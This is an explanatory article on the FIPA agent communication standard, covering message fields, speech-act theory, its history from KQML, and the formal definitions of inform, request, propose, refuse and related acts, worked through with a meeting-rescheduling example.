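# FIPA message types for software agents: how inform, request, propose and refuse work, and why they do not reveal what a message is for

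## Where typed messages between agents came from, and what one contains

The FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL) is a standard format for messages between software agents, which are programs that act on their own behalf or for someone else. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, issued it as a finished standard in December 2002. Every message has a label, called the performative, such as `inform`, `request`, `propose` or `refuse`. The performative names the communicative act, which is what the sender does by sending the message.

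Suppose Ana wants to move a meeting with Ben from 10:00 to 11:00, and both of them leave their diaries to agents. Ana's agent could send Ben's agent this request:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name ana-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name ben-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name ben-agent)
       (move-meeting budget-review \"10:00\" \"11:00\")))"
  :language fipa-sl
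  :ontology office-calendar
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id ana-agent-417
  :reply-with move-1
  :in-reply-to free-hours-3
  :reply-by 20261207T090000000)
```

The layout follows the sample messages in FIPA's own documents; `move-meeting` and `office-calendar` are made-up names.

### The fields of a message

The first word, `request`, is the performative. FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) makes this the only compulsory field, though FIPA expects most messages to have a sender, a receiver and content as well.

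The `sender` field names the agent that performs the act. An agent may omit it to stay anonymous. The `receiver` field holds one name or a set of names. A message to a set counts as the same act towards each member, so an agent that sends an `inform` to three others intends each of them to believe the content.

The `content` field holds what the act is about, here the action of Ben's agent moving the budget review. FIPA leaves the receiver to interpret this field, and warns that the same expression may refer to different things for the sender and the receiver. The `language` field gives the formal language of the content (here SL, FIPA's own logical language), and the `ontology` field gives the shared vocabulary that defines `move-meeting`.

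The remaining fields keep track of the conversation. `protocol` gives the rule for which message may follow which. An agent that opens a conversation under such a rule must also supply a globally unique `conversation-id`, which later messages in the exchange repeat. FIPA suggests using the sender's own unique name followed by a running number. `reply-with` is a tag for one message, so Ben's agent will copy `move-1` into the `in-reply-to` field of its answer. Ana's agent has done the same with `free-hours-3`, the tag of an earlier message in which Ben's agent listed the hours still open. `reply-by` is the latest time at which Ana's agent would like to have an answer, by the clock on its own machine. This deadline applies only to the next message, not to the whole conversation.

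The example omits two of the thirteen standard fields because it doesn't need them. `reply-to` redirects replies to another agent, and `encoding` records how the sender has encoded the content. Developers may add their own fields if the names begin with `X-`, but FIPA does not require other agents to interpret these in a particular way. FIPA reserved none of the standard fields for the reason behind a request or for the harm the requested action might do.

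An agent that cannot process a field can answer with `not-understood`. It is the only act that every compliant agent must support, according to the *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002), the companion document that defines the labels.

### Force and content

The idea of labelling a message with the act it performs comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), and his student John Searle held that when people utter a sentence they ordinarily do something, such as assert, ask, promise or order. Austin called this an illocutionary act, and used "force" to mean how the hearer is to take the utterance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a speaker may mean as a prediction, a command or a threat, so a hearer can understand every word and still not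 know which is meant.

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), writes the structure of such an act as F(p), where F is the force and p the propositional content. The same p can go with different Fs. Gómez, in *Agent-Communication Languages*, a set of lecture notes on the FIPA standard, takes the content "the door is closed" and puts it under three forces:

| Force | Sentence | Nearest FIPA act |
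|---|---|---|
| Informing | The door is closed. | `inform` |
| Inquiring | Is the door closed? | `query-if` |
| Requesting | Please close the door. | `request` |

FIPA's acts fit this scheme, except that the content of a `request` is an action, while the content of an `inform` or a `query-if` is a proposition. The third message would therefore contain an expression for closing the door rather than the sentence "the door is closed". This is close to Searle's view, in which the content of a request is always that the hearer does some future action.

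Content can also vary while force stays fixed. Covington (1997), in *Speech Acts, Electronic Commerce, and KQML*, points out that a question about the weather and a question about dogs have the same force and differ only in subject matter. Covington warns that anyone who divides speech acts into very fine classes has probably begun to sort them by subject matter as well as force.

People seldom name the force of what they say. In one of Covington's examples a speaker announces a trip to New York the following week. The words may be no more than a statement of plans, but they may also amount to an offer, a promise or a threat, and hearers work out which from the context. Covington's case for doing otherwise in software is practical. Inference of this kind is elaborate and sometimes goes wrong, so an artificial language should mark the force of each message openly and always in the same way.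 There was some evidence that the philosophers' categories would fit machines at all: Scott Moore, whose results Covington reports, analysed commercial data-exchange messages, securities transactions and the internal messages of the Macintosh operating system, and found in them much the same variety of acts as in human speech, with a few gaps. (Computers do not normally offer each other condolences.)

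It is harder to say how many kinds of force there are. Austin proposed five classes, but Searle objected that these were really classes of English verbs and followed no consistent principle. "Describe", for instance, appears in two of them. Searle's own five classes rest chiefly on what he calls illocutionary point, the characteristic aim of a type of act.

- Representatives, such as statements and predictions, commit the speaker to the truth of a proposition.
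- Directives, such as requests, orders and questions, are attempts to get the hearer to do something.
- Commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to a future course of action.
- Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, express the speaker's attitude to a state of affairs that the speaker takes for granted.
- Declarations, such as "You're fired" or "I appoint you chairman", bring about the state of affairs they describe, usually because the speaker holds a position in some institution.

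Two further criteria go with the point. The first is the state of mind that the act expresses, which is belief for a statement, desire for a request and intention for a promise. The second is what Searle calls direction of fit, which he explains with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his purchases match his list, while the detective was supposed to make his list match the purchases. If both lists say bacon but the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by changing his list, but the shopper cannot. A statement is supposed to match the world, as the detective's list is, while a request or a promise is supposed to bring the world into line with it, as the shopper's list is.

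Searle also uses the word "purpose" for illocutionary point, which can cause confusion. In his sense, the purpose of a request is always to get the hearer to do something, whether the speaker is arranging a meeting or selling a house. His classes do not sort by the other kind of purpose, the end that the whole exchange serves. They also do not separate requests from commands, which have the same point but differ in other elements of force, such as the speaker's standing. A general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, but the same words from the private to the general would be a request.

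FIPA cites Searle for force and propositional content, and introduces its two main acts under the headings "The Assertive Inform" and "The Directive Request". (Later writers often say "assertive" where Searle said "representative".) The library has no act of commanding separate from `request`, and no acts for thanking or appointing. It includes only some of the acts found in human speech, selected for programs that exchange information and divide up work.

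### From KQML to the FIPA standard

Speech acts entered agent software through the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) recounts that dozens of researchers from universities and industry wanted knowledge-based programs to share and reuse their knowledge. They divided the problem into three layers, each with its own language. KIF was for propositions, and Ontolingua was for defining vocabularies. The third language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), expressed the sender's attitude to a proposition, such as whether the sender was asserting it or asking about it.

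A KQML message looks much like a FIPA one. In the standard example, an agent asks for the price of IBM shares with the performative `ask-one` and the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)`, and a stock server answers with `tell`. KQML software ignored the content of a message except to find where it ended. Programs could therefore analyse and deliver messages whose content they could not read, using only the performative and the surrounding fields.

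The designers of KQML also borrowed the word "performative", but used it loosely. In philosophy, a performative is an utterance that succeeds simply because the speaker says he is doing the thing, as in "I hereby request you to turn on the computer". Philip Cohen objected that many KQML message types are not performatives in this sense, because an agent cannot accomplish them just by sending a message. Labrou and colleagues acknowledge this history but keep the word. FIPA also kept it, as the name of the field that gives the message type.

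A more damaging complaint was that nobody had fixed what the labels meant. For its first years KQML had only an informal and partial description. According to Covington's summary of their criticism, Cohen and Hector Levesque found it unclear in the 1993 version whether applying `deny` to a `tell` retracted the earlier statement or asserted that it was false, which a receiver would need to treat differently. Some labels, such as `achieve`, seemed to name the effect the sender hoped for rather than the act itself. KQML also had no way to make a promise, a serious gap in a language that people hoped to use for commerce. Covington adds that `sorry` could mean either "there are no more answers" or "I cannot deal with your message".

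Labrou and Finin later offered repairs in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, defining message types by what the sender and receiver must believe, want or intend before and after a message. Their definition of `tell` requires the sender to know that the receiver wants to know whether the content is true, so an agent may not volunteer information with it. Labrou, Finin and Peng noticed this and suggested a second label, `proactive-tell`, for agents that offer information unasked.

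FIPA began as a separate, largely industrial project. Chiariglione, one of FIPA's founders, dates the idea to December 1995 and the first meeting to April 1996 at Imperial College, London (*A guided tour to FIPA*, 1997). On 5 September 1996, representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva. At a meeting in Tokyo that October, members chose four applications to guide the first specification: a personal assistant, personal travel assistance, audio-visual entertainment, and the management of communication networks. Among the most active early participants were telecommunications and technology firms such as British Telecom, France Telecom, Siemens and NEC (Labrou and Finin, *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*).

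Labrou and Finin describe the syntax of the resulting language as identical to KQML's, apart from the names of some primitives. FIPA changed the foundation by defining every act in a formal logic of belief, uncertainty and intention, so that two developers who disagreed about a label could settle the matter by consulting the definition. The set of acts grew from the 20 that Gómez lists, writing while the 1999 specifications were in progress, to 22 in the 2002 library. The additions are `proxy` and `propagate`, with which an agent asks another to pass a message on.

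In December 2002 FIPA's members voted to promote 23 experimental specifications to standards, according to the news log of UMBC ebiquity (2005), a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The specifications for the message structure and the act library are both dated 3 December 2002. In June 2005 the IEEE, the professional body for engineers, accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee.

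Programmers could use the language through platforms such as JADE and JACK, which provided ready-made Java components for running agents and handling their messages. It did not spread far beyond that community. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its uptake as academic and defence use, and attributes this to the complexity of managing ontologies and to verbose XML encodings. The survey gives no usage figures, and XML can only be part of the explanation, because FIPA also approved the plain-text encoding used in the meeting example above. Agreeing on an ontology, or shared vocabulary, is a more plausible obstacle, since agents need one whatever the encoding.

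The designers of both languages nevertheless thought it worth telling a receiver what kind of act a message is before it looks at the content. When Ben's agent reads the word `request`, it knows that another agent wants it to do something. Under FIPA's definition, that action can be anything the receiver is capable of, and the examples in the act library range from picking up a box to changing a password, so the receiver can't identify the action from the label alone.

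## How the standard defines inform and request

A receiver that knows FIPA's definitions can infer more from the word `request` than that the sender wants something. FIPA defined each act by the conditions that must hold before an agent performs it, which mostly concern that agent's own mental state, and by the result the agent intends. Four acts are basic (`inform`, `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`), and FIPA built the other eighteen from them.

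The definitions came from France Télécom. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget offered FIPA the message language of ARTIMIS, a system that could hold spoken conversations with people. ARTIMIS planned what to say the same way it planned any other action, by looking for something it could do that would achieve its goal. FIPA kept this approach, so each definition resembles an entry in a planning program's list of available actions, giving the conditions for using the message and the expected result.

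### Beliefs, intentions and actions

The definitions use a small logical vocabulary. An agent may believe a proposition or be uncertain about it. An agent is uncertain about a proposition if it does not believe it but thinks it more likely to be true than false. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, because an agent that has no idea either way does not count as uncertain.

The standard defines intention in terms of persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something and stays committed to it until it believes that the goal either holds or never can. An intention is a persistent goal that also makes the agent act, and so sets off planning. The standard also has three expressions for actions, which mean that an action has just taken place, that it can take place, and that a particular agent performs it.

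| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bᵢφ | Agent i believes φ. |
| Uᵢφ | Agent i is uncertain about φ but thinks it likelier than not. |
| Iᵢφ | Agent i intends to bring about φ. |
| Done(a) | Action a has just taken place. |
| Feasible(a) | Action a can take place. |
| Agent(i, a) | Agent i, and nobody else, ever performs a. |
| Bifᵢφ | Agent i believes φ or believes its opposite. |
| Uifᵢφ | Agent i thinks φ likely or thinks its opposite likely. |

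The other symbols are standard in logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". Expressions can nest, so BᵢIⱼDone(a) means that i believes that j intends to do a.

FIPA models belief with a standard logic called KD45. An agent in this logic can be wrong about the world, but its beliefs never contradict one another, they include everything that follows from them, and it always knows what it believes. No real program meets these conditions, and FIPA stated that it was not prescribing a design. A program may store its goals and intentions as explicit data, or they may be only implicit in the assumptions its programmer made. Even a simple database program can therefore take part, but its "beliefs" are hard for an outsider to check.

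### Preconditions and effects

Each act has feasibility preconditions (FP), which are the conditions for performing it, and a rational effect (RE), which is the result an agent performs it to achieve. FIPA divides the preconditions into two groups. Ability preconditions concern whether the agent can perform the act at all. For example, an agent must believe something to assert it sincerely. Context-relevance preconditions concern whether the act has any point in the circumstances. An agent may be able to promise something, for example, but the promise would be pointless if the agent thinks the other party doesn't need it. FIPA links context-relevance preconditions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and keep it relevant.

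To explain the rational effect, FIPA uses the example of Harry, who wants to have a barbecue and needs to know if it is raining. He asks Sally about the rain, rather than whether she has bought Acme stock, because the expected result is that she will tell him what he needs to know. But Sally is independent and may be busy, so Harry can't assume that she will answer.

A strictly compliant program may send a message only when the preconditions hold, as *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out. An agent chooses an act for its effect but cannot assume that the effect will follow. In the 2001 experimental version of the library, FIPA required anyone proposing a new act to supply a formal model of its preconditions and effect. The 2002 version omits this rule.

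### Inform

The definition of `inform`, with i as the sender and j as the receiver, is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼφ
```

Before Ana's agent asked for the meeting to be moved, Ben's agent had sent it messages listing the hours still open in Ben's diary. Suppose one of those messages was an `inform` with the content "Ben is free at 11:00".

The first clause, Bᵢφ, requires Ben's agent to believe that Ben is free at 11:00, but he need not actually be free. If his diary is out of date, the agent can perform the act properly and still pass on something false.

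The second clause is about the receiver. Ben's agent must not believe that Ana's agent already has a view on the matter, whether a settled belief or a leaning, for or against. Ben's agent can meet this condition without finding out what Ana's agent thinks, because it only has to lack the belief that Ana's agent has a view. FIPA's reasoning is that an agent cannot rationally intend to bring about something it believes is already the case, including another agent's knowing something.

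The effect, Bⱼφ, is that Ana's agent comes to believe that Ben is free. This goes further than the corresponding act in KQML, the older message language. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) reproduces Labrou and Finin's definition of KQML's `tell`, under which a `tell` is complete once the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, even if the receiver does not come to believe it. Sadek and colleagues therefore translated `tell` as an `inform` whose content is "i believes φ".

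FIPA calls the two-clause precondition the "operationalised" version. It also prints a complete theoretical version, which no program could check clause by clause because it has infinitely many clauses. In the full version, Ben's agent must not believe that Ana's agent believes that Ben's agent doesn't believe Ben is free. It also must not believe that Ana's agent believes that Ben's agent believes that Ana's agent believes he is free. Both series continue through every further layer of belief about belief. The first series has a practical point, since an agent would have little reason to expect an `inform` to work on a receiver that already thinks the sender doesn't believe the statement.

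### Confirm and disconfirm

Two other basic acts also aim to change what the receiver believes. They differ from `inform` in what the sender thinks the receiver already believes.

```
<i, confirm(j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ BᵢUⱼφ
  RE: Bⱼφ

<i, disconfirm(j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Bᵢ(Uⱼφ ∨ Bⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼ¬φ
```

An agent uses `confirm` when it believes the receiver already thinks the proposition is likely. It uses `disconfirm` when it believes the receiver accepts, or leans towards, a false proposition. The content of a `disconfirm` is that false proposition. In FIPA's example, an agent tries to correct another's belief that sharks are mammals by sending `disconfirm` with the content "a shark is a mammal".

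If Ben's agent wants Ana's agent to believe that Ben is free at 11:00, the choice of act works out as follows.

| What Ben's agent believes about Ana's agent | Proper act | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | `inform` | Ben is free at 11:00. |
| It thinks Ben is probably free. | `confirm` | Ben is free at 11:00. |
| It thinks Ben is busy, or probably busy. | `disconfirm` | Ben is not free at 11:00. |
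| It already believes Ben is free. | None | |

Sadek and colleagues first defined `inform` to exclude only receivers who already believed the content, so it overlapped with the other two acts. They then narrowed the definition so that an agent would never have to choose between two permitted acts with the same effect.

They claimed only that *at most* one act would fit, and sometimes none does. Suppose Ben's agent knows that Ana's agent has looked Ben up in a shared calendar, but not what the calendar showed. It believes that Ana's agent has some view about 11:00, which rules out `inform`. But it doesn't know which view, so it cannot satisfy the preconditions of `confirm` or `disconfirm` either. A person would simply say that Ben is free, but an agent that followed the definitions strictly would have to find out more first or send a different message.

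Designers who borrow the labels now tend to drop the conditions on the receiver. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a table of FIPA-inspired message types for agents built on large language models, in which `inform` means only that the sender believes something and `request` only that the sender wants something done. The table also gives `confirm` a new meaning, acknowledging that a task is complete. This is closer to how people use the word, but an agent following the 2002 standard and one following the 2026 table could interpret the same `confirm` differently.

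### From a goal to a message

FIPA's formal annex connects these definitions to behaviour through five properties that it expects rational agents to have. Three concern the sender.

Under Property 1, an agent that intends some result also intends to perform one of the acts it knows that have this result as their rational effect, provided it has no reason against doing so. France Télécom later built this into an extension of JADE, the Java platform for agents. Pautret (2006) explains in *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* that when an agent intends another agent to believe p, it automatically forms a choice between three acts, which are to `inform` the other agent that p, `confirm` that p, or `disconfirm` that not-p. The preconditions of these acts then determine which one it chooses.

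Property 2 deals with preconditions that the agent has not yet met:

```
IᵢDone(a) → BᵢFeasible(a) ∨ IᵢBᵢFeasible(a)
```

An agent that intends to perform an act either believes that it can or intends to come to believe that it can. If Ben's agent has not yet checked his diary but wants to tell Ana's agent that he is free, this property gives it a reason to check.

Under Property 3, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends the act's rational effect, or IᵢDone(a) → IᵢRE(a). FIPA's English description of `inform` includes the sender's intention that the receiver come to believe the content. The FP line omits this intention because Property 3 already supplies an intention of this kind for every act.

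Sadek and colleagues state the same property more strongly, saying that an agent cannot intend to perform a communicative act for any reason other than its rational effect. Under the formula, the effect need only be one of the things the agent intends. Ana may want the later meeting because her train gets in at 10:30, and her agent may know this. The formula allows such a further reason, but neither version includes it in the definition of the act.

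### Request

```
<i, request(j, a)>
  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ BᵢAgent(j, a) ∧ ¬BᵢIⱼDone(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

Now Ana's agent is the sender i, Ben's agent is the receiver j, and a is the action of moving the budget review from 10:00 to 11:00.

The first clause, FP(a)[i\j], covers the preconditions of the *requested action* that concern the sender's own state of mind. Sadek and colleagues paraphrase it as meaning that the action is performable as far as the sender is concerned. Moving a meeting may have no such preconditions. A programmer might define the action to require an existing meeting and a free hour, but these are facts about the diary, not about what Ana's agent believes. The clause matters more when the requested action is itself a message. For example, Ana's agent can ask to be told whether Ben is free only if it doesn't already know.

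Under the second clause, Ana's agent must believe that Ben's agent is the one who would move the meeting. FIPA's `Agent` expression means that no other agent ever performs the action, so a general wish for somebody to move the meeting would not be enough.

The last clause keeps requests from being pointless. Ana's agent must not believe that Ben's agent already intends to move the meeting.

If the request succeeds, its effect is Done(a), meaning the meeting has just moved. Any action expression can replace the variable a, so the same three clauses apply to every request. None of them covers the sender's authority to ask, and no separate clause covers the receiver's ability to do what is asked.

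FIPA printed this definition twice in the same document, and the two versions differ in the last precondition. The main text has ¬BᵢIⱼDone(a), as above. The annex has Bᵢ¬PGⱼDone(a), where PG stands for a persistent goal. There are two changes here:

- The "not" has moved. In the main text it is enough that Ana's agent has no belief that Ben's agent intends the move. Under the annex it must positively believe that Ben's agent lacks the goal. An agent that contacts a stranger and knows nothing of its plans may send a request under the first version but not under the second.
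- A persistent goal has replaced the intention. Every intention is a persistent goal, but an agent could be committed to moving the meeting at some point without yet having begun to act on it. The main text would let Ana's agent send its request even if it knew this, while the annex would not.

Both changes make the annex stricter, so the main text allows every request that the annex allows, and some that it doesn't. The annex probably preserves an older wording, because the formula in Sadek and colleagues' submission uses the persistent goal, whereas FIPA (2000) already used intention in its separate specification of the act. Neither text clearly takes precedence, because FIPA says both that the annex is binding on agents that claim to conform and that it adds nothing to the rest of the document.

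The main text's version is at least easier to program. In the JADE extension, an agent checks the preconditions of a basic act by querying its own store of beliefs before it sends the message. A "does not believe" condition can hold just because the store contains nothing on the subject. To satisfy the annex, Ana's agent would need some evidence about the goals of Ben's agent, and FIPA does not explain how to get it.

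### What the receiver may conclude

Properties 4 and 5 concern an agent that observes an act, normally its receiver. With i still as the sender and j as the receiver, they are:

```
Property 4: Bⱼ(Done(a) ∧ Agent(i, a) → IᵢRE(a))
Property 5: Bⱼ(Done(a) → FP(a))
```

Here a stands for the message itself, not the action it requests. By Property 4, the receiver believes that the sender intends the message's rational effect. When the request arrives, Ben's agent may therefore conclude that Ana's agent intends it to move the meeting. From the earlier `inform`, Ana's agent could conclude that Ben's agent intended it to believe that Ben was free.

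FIPA adds that this is a simplification. More precisely, the sender intends *the receiver to believe* that the sender intends the effect. This is the safer inference. If a sender asked for the meeting to move while hoping that nothing would happen, the simple version would be false, but the sender would still want Ben's agent to believe that it wanted the move.

Property 5 lets the receiver infer the preconditions that persist after the act, which FIPA describes as the ones that do not refer to time. The sender's belief in the content of an `inform` normally persists, so Ana's agent may conclude that Ben's agent believes Ben is free at 11:00. The other precondition is less likely to persist, because after sending the message Ben's agent may well think that Ana's agent knows.

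Pautret shows how a working program draws these conclusions. In the example, an agent receives an `inform` that the temperature is ten. It records that the sender believes this and intends the agent to believe it too. It then decides whether to believe it itself, a further step called belief transfer.

A request to wait for a short time goes through the same stages. The requested action has no preconditions and the persistent precondition is "true", so the receiver learns only that the sender intends it to wait. If the receiver accepts an "intention transfer", it adopts the intention, starts to wait and can reply with `agree`. Otherwise it can reply with `refuse`.

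The software goes further than the standard allows in one respect. FIPA states that an agent cannot assume that sending a message will produce its rational effect. Yet in Pautret's diagram for the `inform`, the receiver also records that the sender now believes it has convinced the receiver that the temperature is ten. The sending agent likewise stores an act's postconditions once it has sent the message.

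### What sending a message does not guarantee

FIPA's plainest statement about requests is in its entry for `cancel`, the act of telling another agent that the sender no longer intends it to do something. To stop Ben's agent halfway through a task, Ana's agent would have to send a request to stop, which FIPA notes Ben's agent would be free to ignore. Under these definitions, Ben's agent learns what Ana's agent wants but gets no reason to comply.

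Sadek and colleagues observed that without some minimum of cooperation, an agent that understood a question perfectly would still have no obligation to answer it. Their submission therefore included a separate rule, the Minimal Cooperativeness Protocol, which requires an agent to adopt any intention it recognises in another agent, unless it has an objection. The 2002 library contains no such general rule, so two agents could follow its definitions of `inform` and `request` exactly and one of them could still wait forever for a reply.

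An `inform` may not work either, because FIPA leaves the receiver to decide whether to believe the content, depending on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability. Vieira and colleagues make the same point about people. Whether I believe you when you tell me that the door is open depends on how I am disposed towards you. In the JADE extension, programmers write these dispositions themselves. One of Pautret's examples is a temperature sensor that accepts what other agents tell it about anything except the temperature. Another is a "son" agent that adopts intentions only from its "mother" and refuses requests from everyone else.

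Under FIPA's definition, an agent cannot properly perform an `inform` unless it believes the content, so it is odd that FIPA also mentions sincerity. A receiver that applied Property 5 to every message would never have reason to doubt a sender's sincerity. In a footnote, FIPA concedes that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but places such cases outside the scope of the standard. Ben's agent would therefore have no approved way to invent a client meeting to hide a job interview. It could decline to answer, however, and FIPA does provide for an agent that will not let another know what it believes.

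Formal theories can also account for insincere speech. *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication* (Cohen and Levesque, 1988) distinguishes true requests from insincere or nonserious imperatives. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) keeps FIPA's `inform` label but relaxes the condition that the speaker believe the content. It then compares what the speaker asserts with what the speaker believes, and separately with the facts.

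Icard and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner named Pablo, under interrogation, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house. To mislead his captors, he tells them that Ramon is in the cemetery, but Ramon really is there, and they find and kill him. Icard and colleagues call this an "erroneous lie" because the speaker is dishonest but what he says is true. It would not count as a proper `inform` under FIPA's definition, since Pablo does not believe what he tells them. An honest mistake would count, such as Ben's agent reporting from an old diary that Ben is free when he is not.

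## How propose, refuse and the other acts are built from the basic four

Ben's agent could answer the request to move the budget review by agreeing, refusing, or offering 11:30 instead of 11:00. FIPA has a label for each of these answers and defined all of them in terms of `inform`, `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`, so the derived acts are essentially abbreviations. In its preliminary library of 2000, FIPA wanted any new act to meet a fairly general need that would be cumbersome to meet by combining existing acts.

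FIPA built the other acts from the basic four in three ways. Most often, it limited a basic act to a particular form of content. It also joined acts in sequence, written `;`, and as alternatives, written `|`, where an agent performs only one of them.

### The 22 acts

| Act | Plain meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| `inform` | Tell the receiver that something is true. | Basic |
| `confirm` | Tell a receiver that already thinks something likely that it is true. | Basic |
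| `disconfirm` | Tell a receiver that believes something, or thinks it likely, that it is false. | Basic |
| `request` | Ask the receiver to do something. | Basic |
| `propose` | Offer to do something on a condition. | `inform`: if the receiver intends the sender to do it, the sender intends it too |
| `accept-proposal` | Accept another agent's offer. | `inform`: the sender intends the receiver to act |
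| `reject-proposal` | Turn down another agent's offer. | `inform`: the sender does not intend the receiver to act, with a reason |
| `agree` | Agree to do what another agent asked. | `inform`: the sender intends to act |
| `failure` | Report that an attempt failed. | `inform`: the sender tried, the action is not done, and the sender no longer intends it |
| `not-understood` | Report that a message made no sense. | `inform`: the sender did not understand what the receiver did, with a reason |
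| `request-when` | Ask for an action once a condition becomes true. | `inform`: the sender intends the receiver to act at that point |
| `request-whenever` | Ask for an action every time a condition becomes true. | `inform`: the sender intends the receiver to act each time |
| `subscribe` | Ask for a value, and for news whenever it changes. | `request-whenever` for an `inform-ref`, and so an `inform` |
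| `proxy` | Ask the receiver to send a message to other agents. | `inform`: the sender intends the receiver to send it |
| `inform-if` | Tell the receiver whether something is true. | Choice between two `inform` acts |
| `inform-ref` | Tell the receiver what fits a description. | Choice among any number of `inform` acts |
| `query-if` | Ask whether something is true. | `request` for an `inform-if` |
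| `query-ref` | Ask what fits a description. | `request` for an `inform-ref` |
| `cfp` | Call for proposals. | `query-ref` about the terms, and so a `request` |
| `cancel` | Withdraw a wish for an action. | `disconfirm`: the sender intends the action |
| `refuse` | Decline to do something. | `disconfirm` that the action is feasible, then `inform` with a reason |
| `propagate` | Give the receiver a message and have it passed on. | The enclosed act, then an `inform` |

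Payne's (2018) university lecture slides, *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, simplify this by treating `inform` and `request` as the only basic acts and all others as defined from them. This doesn't work for `confirm` or `disconfirm`, because both require the sender to believe that the receiver already has a view on the matter, which `inform` rules out whatever its content.

### Questions

FIPA treats a question as a request for information. With ≡ meaning "is by definition the same as", the yes-or-no question works like this:

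```
<i, inform-if(j, φ)> ≡ <i, inform(j, φ)> | <i, inform(j, ¬φ)>
<i, query-if(j, φ)>  ≡ <i, request(j, <j, inform-if(i, φ)>)>
```

If Ana's agent sends a `query-if` with the content "Ben is free at 11:00", it is requesting that Ben's agent either inform it that Ben is free or inform it that he isn't. FIPA calls this choice `inform-if` and classes it as a macro act, which an agent can plan or request but never perform directly. Ben's agent therefore answers with an ordinary `inform`. `inform-ref` is also a macro act, so two of the 22 labels should never appear at the head of a message, only inside the content of another one.

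Ana's agent may use `query-if` only if it has no view, not even a leaning, on whether Ben is free at 11:00. If it thinks he probably is and wants to check, it has to instead ask Ben's agent to `confirm` or `disconfirm`. FIPA works out the preconditions of this question in its annex but gives it no label, so the agent would have to write it out in full as a `request`.

To ask a question such as "when" or "who", an agent sends a `query-ref`, which requests that the receiver perform an `inform-ref`. In FIPA's example, an agent asks who the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is and receives an `inform` that it is Tony Blair. The list of possible answers can be infinite even when the number of things is finite, because each thing can be described in endless ways. For example, Paris is also the capital of France and the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

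A call for proposals, `cfp`, is a `query-ref` about the terms on which the receiver would do something. In FIPA's example, a buyer wants 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10. FIPA notes that the rational effect of the `cfp` is the value of the price rather than a proposal, but the seller in the example replies with a `propose`, offering the plums for $5.

### Propose

Suppose Ben's agent can't manage 11:00, but is willing to move the review to 11:30 if Room 4 is free. It can send a `propose`, which FIPA defines as follows:

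```
<i, propose(j, <i, act>, φ)> ≡ <i, inform(j, α)>
  where α = Iⱼ Done(<i, act>, φ) → Iᵢ Done(<i, act>, φ)
```

Here i is Ben's agent, j is Ana's agent, and φ is the condition that Room 4 is free. `<i, act>` is the action performed by i, in this case moving the review. `Done` now takes a second argument, and `Done(a, φ)` means that a has just happened and that φ was true immediately before.

The left half of α is that Ana's agent intends Ben's agent to move the review with Room 4 free, and the right half is that Ben's agent intends the same thing. The arrow makes the right half depend on the left. Ben's agent then performs an `inform` whose content is the whole conditional. In plain English, Ben's agent tells Ana's agent, "If you want me to do this on these terms, I will."

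A proposal has the same preconditions and effect as any `inform`. Ben's agent must believe the conditional, and must not believe that Ana's agent already has a view about it. The rational effect is only that Ana's agent comes to believe the conditional, so it can be fully achieved even if Ana's agent rejects the proposal.

FIPA's English description puts these steps in order: Ana's agent adopts the intention and tells Ben's agent, and then Ben's agent adopts it too. The formula leaves out both the order and the notification. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If Ana's agent has no intention yet about 11:30, it knows that it has none, and since agents in this logic believe everything that follows from their beliefs, it already believes the conditional. Ben's agent can work this out too. So if Ben's agent believes that Ana's agent has no such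 intention yet, as is surely normal when making an offer, it may not properly send the proposal. FIPA can't have meant this, and a developer would do better to follow the English description.

A smaller difficulty is that the condition is part of the intention. An agent that bids a price for a job doesn't necessarily want to pay that price, and may be willing to accept another. FIPA acknowledged this in a note for future extension but left the formulas unchanged.

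### Accept-proposal and agree

If Ana's agent likes the idea of 11:30, it replies with `accept-proposal`. Had Ben's agent instead been happy with the original request for 11:00, it would have replied with `agree`. With i as the sender of each message, the definitions are:

```
<i, accept-proposal(j, <j, act>, φ)> ≡ <i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(<j, act>, φ))>
<i, agree(j, <i, act>, φ)>           ≡ <i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(<i, act>, φ))>
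```

`accept-proposal` and `agree` both inform the receiver that the sender intends an action to be done. They differ only in who does it, the receiver in `accept-proposal` and the sender in `agree`.

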